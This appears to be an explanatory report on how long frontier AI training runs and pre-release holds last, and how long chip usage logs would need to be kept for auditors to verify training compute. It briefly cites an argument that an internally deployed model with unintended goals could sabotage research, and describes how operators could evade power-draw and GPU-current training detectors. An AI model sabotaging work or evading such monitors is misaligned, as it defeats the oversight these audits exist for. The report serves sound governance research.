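# How long frontier AI training runs last, how long models are held before release, and how long compute records must be kept to cover both

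## Stages of training and the records kept by AI chips

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It consists mainly of weights, the many billions of numbers that set the strength of the connections in an artificial neural network. Training adjusts those numbers a little at a time until the network does its task well. This takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

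Some laws attach duties to a model based on how much computation was used to train it. Researchers have also proposed that chips or data centers keep logs, so that an outsider could later work out how a developer trained a model and whether the developer's statements about the training were true. The logs must still exist when the outsider asks for them, so how long to keep them depends largely on how long developers spend training a model and how long they then hold it before public release.

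### One model from first experiments to later updates

A hypothetical developer starts work on a new model in January. For two months, its researchers train many small experimental models, each for hours or days, to choose the data mix and network design before they commit a large cluster of chips. They discard most of these models.

Pretraining begins on 1 March. In this first and usually longest stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of data. A language model does this mostly by guessing the next piece of a text. The developer pretrains the model in one training run, which is one continuous effort, including pauses, to train a model's weights on a set of chips. Pauses are normal. When a chip fails, engineers resume from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. The wall-clock duration of a run is the calendar time from its first step to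 its last, including pauses. This run lasts 100 days, and pretraining ends on 8 June.

When pretraining ends, the developer has a base model, which can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant. From 9 June to 31 July the developer does post-training, which covers all the later training that turns a base model into a usable system. This includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, while earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more data. A record of pretraining alone would therefore leave out much of what makes a current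 model capable.

On 6 July, with post-training still under way, the developer's engineers begin using an early version of the model to write code. This is internal deployment, the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems before or without public release. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), the evaluation group METR argued that the risks start at this stage or earlier. Thieves can steal weights as soon as they exist, employees can misuse a model that no outsider knows about, and a model with unintended goals could sabotage the research it helps with. If METR is right, auditors may want the history of a model that was never released to customers.

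The hold runs from the end of training to general release, when any ordinary customer can use the model. In this case, training ends on 31 July. In August the developer gives a government institute and an independent testing group access to the model so they can look for dangerous capabilities. On 1 September it releases the model to a few selected partners, but this limited release does not end the hold. General release follows on 29 September, so the hold lasts 60 days.

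In December the developer puts the same model through more post-training and ships an update. Several released models may come from one base model in this way, with no new pretraining run. A model's training history is all the training computation that contributed to it, from a stated starting point to its last update. There is some dispute about where that starting point should be, for instance about which earlier models count.

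### What a record could contain and who would want it

A chip usage record is a log, kept by a chip or its data center, of what computation the chip did and when. A full entry would give the time, the chip's identity (such as its serial number), the amount of computation, and a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory. The amount can be measured in chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one ran) or in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part). The fingerprint would be a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the weights. Changing any weight almost certainly changes the string, and nobody can recover the weights from it. An auditor could use the fingerprint to link an hour on a chip to a particular model without seeing the model, whereas the rest of the entry would show that the chip was busy but little about the purpose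 of the work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed chip logs based on this idea.

The most immediate use for such records is to check total training compute against a legal threshold. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model meets the threshold or the provider expects it to, and that the Commission counts the model's lifecycle from the start of the large pretraining run.

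The sum itself is simple:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of the peak achieved

Suppose the imaginary developer pretrained on 3,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. Shavit uses a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the H100 at 16-bit precision. Assuming the run achieved 40 percent of that peak, 100 days of pretraining would come to about 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the European threshold even before post-training is counted. At present a regulator would have to take the developer's word for each of these inputs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the approaches of the EU, the US and the UK and found that none had an independent technical way to check reported training compute.

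Records could also test a developer's account of what its chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes one method, compute accounting, in which software attaches a certificate to each piece of work stating the chip-hours it took. If the auditor knows how many chips the developer has, and the developer says they ran almost continuously, the certificates should add up to nearly all the chip-hours available. Over 30 days, 3,000 chips provide 2.16 million chip-hours. Certificates for only 1.8 million would leave 360,000 unexplained, equal to five days of work by the whole cluster.

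A claimed pause in training can be hard to confirm because the developer will usually keep serving customers. Any activity log would show whether the chips were idle, but chips that answer customers' requests (inference) are busy too. An auditor therefore needs a way to tell training from inference, and one option is to examine the power draw. In large training runs, the chips repeat the same cycle of work in step, so their power draw rises and falls rhythmically. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. On simulated data-center power, it caught at least 96 percent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases, when the operator made no attempt to hide the training. An operator who varied the work per cycle to an extreme degree could escape detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute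 observations, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87 percent of such runs.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes another method, which monitors the current flowing into a GPU, the type of chip most developers train on. The researchers recorded 23.4 hours of current, and their monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that they had hidden among declared inference. The method needs an honest sample of the declared work to start from. An operator who slips training into that sample can defeat the monitor without setting off an alarm. Both methods are at the research stage, and both could confirm a past pause only if somebody had stored the measurements.

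### What exists now and what researchers have only proposed

Operators already log time, chip identity and general activity because they need these records to run their business. Cloud companies record chip-hours, chip types and power draw for billing and fraud detection, and Ansari rates this kind of record as deployable now. But each company's records cover only its own customers, and a developer that trains in its own data center generates no billing records. Facilities also meter their power. The H100 has counters for FLOP, memory accesses and power, but its makers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering when the operator has a reason to cheat.

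NVIDIA, which makes the H100, also offers software that collects such data across thousands of chips. Its Fleet Intelligence service became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Operators who choose to use it install a small program on each machine, which sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data collected, including each chip's serial number, its power draw, and the share of cycles in which its tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in training, were active. An auditor could roughly estimate FLOP from these data but could not tie the estimate to a particular model, because the list has no fingerprint of the weights. The energy counter restarts whenever the operator reloads the chip's driver, so an auditor would have to add up the stored readings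 rather than rely on the last one. NVIDIA also offers a daily check, with digital signatures, that a chip is genuine and its configuration untampered. This check is available on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It covers the state of the chip and does not certify the work the chip has done.

Meters and logs that could withstand a dishonest operator are still proposals. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant metering on the chip would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years to get enough of the new chips into use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates weight logging on the chip as medium feasibility and one to five years away. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious design that adds a guard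 processor to each AI chip. The guard processor would count the computation behind every intermediate result and attach the count to the result as a receipt. An auditor could then trace the receipts from the finished weights back to the random numbers that training started from, and add up the counts.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes leaving the chips unchanged and placing devices on the network cables of existing data centers to hash all the traffic passing through. The auditor receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the underlying data, which the auditor can later demand for a random sample. Cankaya wants this much detail because total training FLOP alone gives little information about whether a developer followed rules on how it builds and uses its models.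 Auditors could re-examine old records with newer software, but only while both the hashes and the underlying data remain in storage. The draft sets no specific storage period and has the operator keep the data for as long as needed.

### A log that deletes its entries after 90 days

The retention period is how long an operator must keep a record, counted from the day the record is made. The monitoring software Fleet Intelligence already has a setting for this, which defaults to 365 days according to NVIDIA's *Settings* page. The user can change it, and the user may be the company being audited.

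Suppose the imaginary developer sets its log to 90 days. The entries for 1 March, the first day of pretraining, disappear on 30 May, more than a week before pretraining ends. When it ends on 8 June, the log covers only the last 90 days of a 100-day run. An auditor who copied the log that evening and analysed it correctly would calculate 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold, even though the run crossed it. By general release on 29 September, the oldest surviving entries date from the beginning of July, so the log has lost all of pretraining and the first three weeks of post-training. With the default of 365 days, it would still hold every entry since 1 March.

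Whether a year, or any other period, is long enough to keep records for real models depends on three lengths of time. The first is the length of training, including any stoppages and the post-training that follows the main run. The second is the hold before release, when the earliest records continue to age and there may be nobody outside the company who knows the model exists. The third is the audit delay, the time from the event that prompts an audit until the auditor has secured the records. This delay depends more on institutions than on engineering. Under the European rules, for example, if the prompting event is that a model meets the threshold, the provider may take two weeks to notify the Commission, and those two weeks count toward the delay.

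## Public figures for the length of pretraining runs

The imaginary developer's pretraining run lasted 100 days, which is close to the public figures for very large models. The fullest collection of those figures comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks how much computation, data and money go into AI models. Its table of training times begins with a vision model from 2010 that took one day and ends with EXAONE 4.0, a language model that LG AI Research published in July 2025. The table also includes systems other than language models, and its longest entry, at 296 days, is OpenAI Five, which played a video game.

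Epoch lists a training duration in days for each model but gives no source, so readers can't tell whether the developer published the figure, it leaked, or Epoch worked it out. The selection below adds the basis for each figure where Epoch's notes or the developer's documents give it.

| Model | Developer | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Days | Basis for the number of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
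| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 | No source given |
| PaLM | Google | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 | No source given |
| BLOOM | BigScience, Hugging Face | 2022 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 117 | No source given |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 | Leaked |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 180 | No source given |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 | Estimated |
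| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 | No source given |
| Nemotron-4 340B | NVIDIA | 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 | Estimated; NVIDIA disclosed chips and utilization |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 | Estimated; Meta disclosed chip-hours and cluster size |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 | Estimated |
| EXAONE 4.0 (32B) | LG AI Research | 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 | No source given |

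"No source given" describes Epoch's table only. The developer may well have published the duration in a paper of its own.

Six of these models passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold for systemic risk, and all six have training times between 89 and 104 days. Training times vary more among smaller models. Epoch's seven entries between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP range from 14 days for Movie Gen Video, Meta's video generator, to 180 days for Falcon-180B.

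Among the six runs, more compute did not mean a longer run. Grok 3 used about 19 times as much compute as Nemotron-4 340B but took two days less, mostly because it used more chips. *Compute-intensive models*, a copy of Epoch's database from early 2025, lists 100,000 H100s for Grok 3 and 6,144 for Nemotron-4. If the pattern is real, a log long enough to cover one of these runs is about long enough to cover any of them, regardless of compute. How reliable the pattern is depends on where the six durations came from.

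### Sources behind the six largest entries

The GPT-4 figure almost certainly comes from a leak. In July 2023 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis published a report on the model, and details from the report soon appeared on Twitter and Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost of the leak, gives a training time of 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 A100 chips, the NVIDIA generation before the H100, running at 32 to 36 percent of their peak speed. Epoch's figure of 95 days is the midpoint of the leaked training time.

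The leaked numbers are consistent with each other. An A100 has a peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so 25,000 of them at 34 percent of peak would do about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days, close to the 2.15 × 10²⁵ in the repost. This is weak support, because whoever compiled the details could have calculated one number from the others. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) also gives 90 to 100 days, but it is not independent confirmation, because Lee works at Epoch and took the estimates from Epoch's database. In the database notes, Epoch describes the GPT-4 compute figure as a rough estimate, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

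NVIDIA disclosed more about Nemotron-4 340B. Epoch's notes credit its technical report with two useful facts: NVIDIA used up to 6,144 H100s, and the chips achieved 41 to 42 percent of their peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. The notes add that the report omits the last ingredient of a hardware estimate, which must be the running time. Epoch calculated the compute separately, from the size of the model (340 billion parameters, which are essentially its weights) and the 9 trillion tokens of training data. A token is a word or a piece of one. The usual approximation is

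training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

which gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On 6,144 chips at 41 to 42 percent of peak, that much computation takes about 83 days. Epoch has 92. Stoppages could explain the difference, and so could a period on fewer chips, since 6,144 was the maximum.

The evidence for Gemini 1.0 Ultra's duration of exactly 100 days is much weaker, and the figure looks like an assumption. Epoch estimated the model's compute partly by comparing its benchmark scores with those of other models and partly from what it calls "guesstimates about the hardware setup", and it rates the whole entry speculative. The 90 days for Grok 3 are also an estimate, and Epoch has since revised that model's compute from 4.6 × 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The duration for Mistral Large has no stated basis. For its successor, Mistral Large 2, Epoch guessed the compute from the cluster Mistral may have used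 and the model's score on one benchmark.

Some estimates may also be circular. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that when a developer does not report chip-time, Epoch may estimate it from public information or by comparison with typical training runs. Someone at Epoch, commenting on the LessWrong post *empirical evidence against the longest training run*, wrote that recent large runs often take up to 90 days and gave Llama 3 as the example. If an estimator fills a gap with about 90 days, the new entry will seem to support that figure. Epoch's table does not show whether Epoch did this for Gemini or Mistral Large. The Llama and Nemotron figures at least rest on numbers that the developers published, and the GPT-4 leak deserves some weight too.

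Even if all six figures were exact and the six models were a random sample of frontier runs, they would provide little information about unusually long runs. If 39 percent of all frontier runs lasted more than 104 days, the longest in this sample, a random six would include none of them about one time in twenty. So, at the 95 percent confidence level, the sample cannot rule out that more than a third of frontier runs last longer than 104 days. It supports the claim that runs of about three months are common, but not the claim that no developer takes six months.

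### Llama 3.1 405B, a run with four possible lengths

Meta published far more about Llama 3.1 405B than most developers publish about their largest models, but the length of its training run can still be estimated at 54, 67, 78 or 89 days.

The 54 days come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, and are a "snapshot period of pre-training" during which Meta counted interruptions. Meta's other figures show that the whole run took longer, although the technology site Notebookcheck wrote of 54 days spent on pretraining. The paper gives a speed of about 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip when the model trained on 16,384 H100s. At that speed, 54 days without a pause would yield 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but pretraining used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

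Dividing the full 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the cluster's speed gives 67 days, the time the computation would have taken if all 16,384 chips had run without interruption. Meta achieved more than 90 percent effective training time (useful training as a share of elapsed time), so accounting for interruptions raises the estimate to at most 75 days.

Chip-hours give a different answer. Meta's model card, which Microsoft reproduces in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model:

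30,840,000 chip-hours ÷ 16,384 chips = 1,882 hours = 78 days

The 78-day estimate assumes that all the chip-hours went into pretraining and that Meta used the whole cluster throughout, and either assumption could be wrong. The card gives the total GPU time for training the model, which may include post-training. If it does, pretraining was shorter than 78 days. The paper says "up to" 16,000 chips and lists one stage of pretraining on 8,192, where the same number of chip-hours takes twice as long. If Meta spent about 13 percent of the chip-hours at that smaller size, the same total would take 89 days.

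Epoch gives the same figure, but does not show in its table how it was derived. Start and end dates would settle how long the run lasted. Without them, any length from 67 to about 90 days is plausible. Although this run is well documented, that range is wider than the 15-day spread among the six largest entries.

Chip-hours matter more than calendar time when calculating total compute, but only calendar time determines whether a log that deletes old entries still covers a whole run. With a 90-day log, an auditor would have 12 days after pretraining ended to copy the full record of a 78-day run, but only one day for an 89-day run.

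### Stoppages caused by hardware failure

A run on thousands of chips stops often, because the chips work together on each training step and the failure of a single GPU may halt the entire job. Meta recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days. It had planned 47 of them for maintenance, such as firmware upgrades, or for changes to the configuration or data. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78 percent of these to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

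Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. The paper attributes 58.7 percent of the unexpected interruptions to GPU problems overall, but its own counts add up to 268 of the 419 interruptions, or 64 percent. The discrepancy seems to come from a wrong percentage in the row for faulty GPUs.

The Llama 3 training job ran for an average of 2.8 hours between interruptions, or 3.1 hours counting only unexpected ones. *TrainMover* (2024), which presents software for keeping training jobs running through interruptions, cites a mean time to failure of 2.7 hours for the same job and 7.9 hours for jobs at Meta on 1,024 chips. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a job 16 times as large, like Llama 3's, would have failed about every half hour. It actually ran more than five times as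 long between failures, so an outsider cannot estimate one cluster's downtime by scaling up another's failure rate.

Failures were frequent, but effective training time was above 90 percent, so Meta lost less than five and a half of the 54 days. Automated systems handled nearly every restart, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. On a cluster this well run, hardware failure lengthens a three-month run by about a week, which would be a poor reason to require a much longer retention period.

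The interruptions make the record harder to read. A log of those 54 days would show the job stopping and resuming hundreds of times, sometimes with replacement chips that have different serial numbers. An auditor with only times and serial numbers would have to take the developer's word that the pieces belonged to one run. Hashes of the weights would help, because a matching hash before and after a stoppage shows that the job resumed from where it left off.

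### DeepSeek-V3 and Salamandra

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model for outsiders to repeat the chip-hour calculation with fewer doubts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.664 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, in a cluster of 2,048:

2,664,000 chip-hours ÷ 2,048 chips = 1,301 hours = 54 days

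The report also gives 3.7 days per trillion tokens, which comes to 55 days for 14.8 trillion tokens, and says pretraining took less than two months. These figures agree, though DeepSeek probably derived them all from the same chip-hours. Meta's 54 days covers only the part of pretraining in which the company counted failures, so its match with DeepSeek's figure for all of pretraining is a coincidence.

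The reported length of pretraining depends partly on which stages the developer counts. After the main stage, DeepSeek trained the model to handle longer texts, which took another 119,000 chip-hours, or two and a half days on the full cluster, and it lists this stage separately. Meta did similar work on about 800 billion tokens and counts it as part of pretraining. For these two models the difference is only a few days, but a rule requiring records "of pretraining" would need to define the term. DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or 57 days on the full cluster, includes post-training but excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data.

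DeepSeek reports that it never had to roll back to an earlier checkpoint because training had gone wrong, but chips may still have failed. At Llama 3's failure rate per chip, a job on 2,048 chips would stop about every 22 hours, or about 60 times in 54 days. The chip-hours may exclude the time lost to such stops, so 54 days is best read as a minimum for the wall-clock duration.

V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the approximation Epoch used for Nemotron-4. This counts only the 37 billion parameters active for each token, not all 671 billion. V3 therefore falls below the European threshold and outside the group of six, but it shows that a developer can pretrain a strong model in well under three months on a modest cluster. Epoch's table of training times has no row for V3, although the report contains the figures needed to add one.

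Even much smaller language models can take a long time to train when the developer has to share its chips, as with the Salamandra family. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives an effective pretraining time of 36 days for the 2-billion-parameter model and 49 days for the 7-billion-parameter model. The 40-billion-parameter model was still training when the report came out, and its developers estimated that the run would take about 215 days in total. That projection is longer than the run of any language model in Epoch's table.

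Those figures leave out some of the waiting. The team began on a new cluster that was not yet in regular service. Faulty GPUs were more likely there, and maintenance and performance tests sometimes made the machines unavailable. Later the cluster opened to other users, and each new job had to queue until enough machines were free. When an error stopped the run, somebody had to submit a new job by hand, unless the team had already scheduled one to start automatically. The report describes the overall effect as a slight increase in the real training time but gives no figure. An auditor would need the dates on the log entries to measure it, because chip-hours do not include time spent in a queue.

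### Models with no public training time

Most of the largest models have no entry in Epoch AI's table of training times. *Compute-intensive models* and a later list from Epoch together name at least 14 models above 10²⁵ FLOP that are missing from the table, more than twice the number with a listed duration. These include GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok-2 and three versions of Claude. The table has no models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and its most recent OpenAI entry is GPT-4. Epoch can often estimate a closed model's compute from its benchmark scores, but it cannot tell from those scores whether the developer used many chips for one month or fewer chips for six.

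The gap also affects research on trends. When Epoch AI studied frontier language models released since 2020, it had duration estimates for only 38 of them. From these, it calculated that training time was growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year. The wider table also covers only notable models. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if, for example, it set a record on a recognized benchmark, received more than 1,000 citations or had significant use. The table could therefore easily omit a long run that produced a disappointing model.

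The table is also out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the database behind it covers more than 3,700 models and was updated in November 2026, yet the newest training time is still EXAONE 4.0's. Hardware has changed a great deal since then. In December 2025 Lee estimated that one Microsoft data center, Fairwater Atlanta, could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. At that rate, a run that reportedly took OpenAI three months would take little more than a day using the whole site. A developer with that much hardware can train a model of the old size very quickly or spend months on a far larger one, and one cannot tell from figures from 2023 and 2024 which it chose.

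It is also unclear whether the undisclosed runs were longer or shorter than those in the table. Closed developers with very large clusters may finish sooner, or they may use those clusters for longer and more ambitious runs. Developers also have reasons to publish some figures and not others. DeepSeek presented its chip-hours as evidence that it had trained V3 cheaply. A company whose run took eight months because of repeated failures would have less to gain from saying so. The Salamandra team did describe its delays, but a project like that has less to lose commercially than a company selling access to a frontier model. The published figures therefore probably overrepresent runs that went well.

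This bias matters more for retention than it would for an average, because a retention period has to cover the longest run that an auditor might need to check. The longest public run times for language models come from developers that worked more slowly than the frontier companies. Falcon-180B took 180 days to reach 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same average speed, its developer would have needed about 474 days to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵. No language model in Epoch's table took nearly that long. A log with NVIDIA's default setting of 365 days would lose the first three and a half months of such a run by the day it finished.

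## Estimating durations that developers do not report

When a developer does not publish the length of a training run, outsiders can estimate it by dividing the total computation by the speed of the cluster, finding the date at which the model's knowledge stops, or piecing together dates from news reports and company filings. The division always produces a number of days, but the other methods often give only a date near the start or end of the run.

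### Dividing total compute by the speed of the cluster

Rearranging the formula for training compute gives the duration:

duration in seconds = training compute ÷ (chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of the peak achieved)

Grok 3 is a convenient example because its developer, xAI, talked openly about its hardware. Epoch AI credits the model with 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If xAI used 100,000 H100s with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and achieved 40 percent of that peak, the sum is:

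3.5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 8.75 million seconds = 101 days

Epoch lists 90 days, which looks like good agreement. Unfortunately the agreement is partly built in. Epoch AI based its compute estimates for the Grok models on training time and available hardware, along with statements from xAI and its owner, Elon Musk. If Epoch started from roughly 90 days and multiplied up to a compute figure, then dividing that figure simply recovers the 90 days. (At 45 percent of peak, the formula gives 90 days exactly.)

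A fair test of this method needs a model whose compute can be counted without knowing how long the run took, such as DeepSeek-V3. Its parameters and training tokens imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second according to Epoch AI. Dividing the compute by the chips' combined speed, at 40 percent of peak, gives 47 days of pretraining. DeepSeek's own chip-hours imply 54 days, a week longer. For Llama 3.1 405B, the same division with the achieved speed Meta published gives 67 days, compared with 78 from the chip-hours and 89 in Epoch's table. With good inputs, the method seems to be off by one to three weeks. It tends to underestimate because it leaves out the time when the chips were stopped.

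The inputs for Grok 3 are much less certain. Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large distributed runs at 30 to 50 percent, and it has published two compute figures for this model. The number of chips is also unclear, because xAI was enlarging the cluster. The table shows the duration in days for each combination of these inputs.

| Compute (FLOP) | Chips | 30% of peak | 40% of peak | 50% of peak |
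|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 135 | 101 | 81 |
| 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 200,000 | 68 | 51 | 41 |
| 4.6 × 10²⁶ (Epoch's earlier figure) | 100,000 | 177 | 133 | 106 |
| 4.6 × 10²⁶ (Epoch's earlier figure) | 200,000 | 89 | 67 | 53 |

Utilization alone changes the estimated duration by almost eight weeks, and it may be below 30 percent. Epoch assumed 15 to 35 percent when it compared research spending with training spending at several AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. At 15 percent, training Grok 3 would have taken 270 days.

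The durations in the 200,000-chip rows are probably too short. Musk announced that all 100,000 H100s in the Colossus cluster had come online over the weekend of 1 September 2024, and that the cluster would double in size within months (Fortune, 2024). *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, a set of notes on the model's launch, says the doubling took 92 days. If that work began straight away, the new chips were ready around the start of December, when pretraining may have been well advanced. If xAI ran on 100,000 chips for 60 days and then on 200,000, all at 40 percent of peak, the run would have lasted 81 days. But no public record shows how many of the new chips joined the run, if any did. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* linked the pretraining to the 100,000 H100s based on timing and context.

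Two other figures suggest a run of about three months. Musk said that pretraining took ten times as much compute as Grok 2, which Epoch AI puts at 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The original cluster would need 87 days to do ten times that much at 40 percent utilization. R&D World reported around 200 million GPU-hours, or 83 days on 100,000 chips. These figures probably all come from xAI, whose public statements Epoch calls "often vague", so they may not be independent. Epoch scaled up its Grok 3 estimate to get one for Grok 4, so any error in the Grok 3 estimate carries over. The Grok 4 estimate is 246 million H100-hours, which could mean a little over 100 days on 100,000 chips or 51 days on 200,000.

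Peak speed causes fewer problems, provided the estimator uses the right figure. Marketing material for the H100 lists about twice the peak speed used here, but that figure is for sparse calculations, a shortcut that does not help in ordinary training. Using it would halve the estimated duration. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones does roughly double the peak speed, and outsiders may not know when a developer has done this.

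For many closed models, nobody outside the developer knows the training compute or the number of chips. Epoch AI sometimes infers the compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on several models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. An error of that size would turn a 100-day run into 45 or 220 days, before counting any error in the number of chips. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Some developers mention training time, but too vaguely to help much. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* notes that a disclosure may be no more specific than "months".

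### Dating a run from what the model knows

Most developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic publishes two dates, one for the training data as a whole and one up to which the model's knowledge is reliable. Outsiders can measure an effective cutoff by testing the model on material with known dates, and the result may differ from the published cutoff.

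The main academic method comes from *Dated Data* (2024), by Cheng and colleagues. It uses perplexity, a score that rises when a model predicts a text badly. The researchers sorted New York Times articles by month and looked for the point where perplexity began to climb. For models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, the climb began in early 2020, matching the known date of the Pile's last web crawl. The articles ran only to the middle of 2020, so this test covered only older models. The researchers also built a version that uses successive edits of Wikipedia pages, and *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used that version to date 13 models.

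Calculating perplexity requires the probability that a model assigns to each piece of a text, which many commercial services do not give customers, but a quiz needs only the model's answers. In 2026 a blogger used events from Wikipedia's day-by-day pages to ask many commercial models what happened on each day, with eight options per question. A model's training data end roughly in the month when its accuracy falls toward one in eight, the rate expected from guessing.

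Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward all showed a knowledge cutoff around late December 2025. The blogger inferred that they share one pretraining run, but separate runs on the same collection of data could equally explain the pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family had a later cutoff than GPT-5.5, and the blogger dated its base model to around late February 2026. The results for Luna, a member of that family, seemed to show knowledge of future events, but this was an artifact of its high error rate throughout the quiz.

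Claude Opus 5 was an exception. Anthropic gives May 2026 for both of its cutoffs, yet the model did no better on recent events than models whose knowledge stops in January. The blogger got the same result with a different type of question and with questions about software package versions. Perhaps Anthropic added a small amount of later text after pretraining, enough to justify the published date but too little for the model to recall daily events. The way models answer could also explain part of the result. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on a 2025 reform that redrew Vietnam's administrative map. Even on changes the models had learned, 12 of 16 gave only the old answer at least 89 percent of the time when the prompt contained no date. An undated question can therefore make a model's training data seem older than it is. This could explain the software results better than the quiz results,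 because the quiz asked about particular days.

Small sets of questions are even riskier. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tested versions of OLMo 2 with training data ending around 2023 on 18 recurring facts, each phrased in three ways. Some answers were current, some were years out of date, and others were invented. A quiz with questions for every day averages out much of this noise. It may still place the cutoff too early, because people keep writing about an event for months, so data collected in January will contain relatively little about December.

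Even an exact data cutoff does not show when training took place. The blogger assumed that a base model is finished at about the time its data end, and acknowledged that the dates would shift if this was wrong. For GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model, the gap was at least a year. The research group EleutherAI trained it on the Pile, a dataset released at the end of 2020, and Epoch's table lists the run as 90 days. A run of that length on the released dataset could not have finished before the spring of 2021, at least a year after the last web crawl in the data.

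That gap is unusually long because the Pile was a fixed public dataset. Frontier developers collect fresh data, but the gap can still be months long. Meta gives December 2023 as the pretraining data cutoff for Llama 3.1 405B, and on 18 April 2024 it announced that its largest Llama 3 model was still training. Using the cutoff as the finishing date would have given an estimate at least 15 weeks too early.

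A run's start is harder to estimate from its training data cutoff than its end is. Meta added more recent web data late in Llama 3's pretraining, which moved the cutoff forward. Other developers may fix their data before training starts. A run could therefore have begun months before its cutoff or weeks after it.

### Press reports and company filings

A leak can give the duration directly, as with the 90 to 100 days reported for GPT-4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* takes that range from the same leak, so it adds no independent support.

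News reports more often give dates that limit when a run could have happened. The full Colossus cluster came online around 1 September 2024, and Epoch dates Grok 3's publication to 17 February 2025, 169 days later. A run that used the whole cluster from the beginning had to fit between those dates, which rules out the 177-day estimate in the table and the 270-day estimate at 15 percent utilization. However, xAI could have started Grok 3 on part of the cluster before September, since NVIDIA says training on Colossus began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

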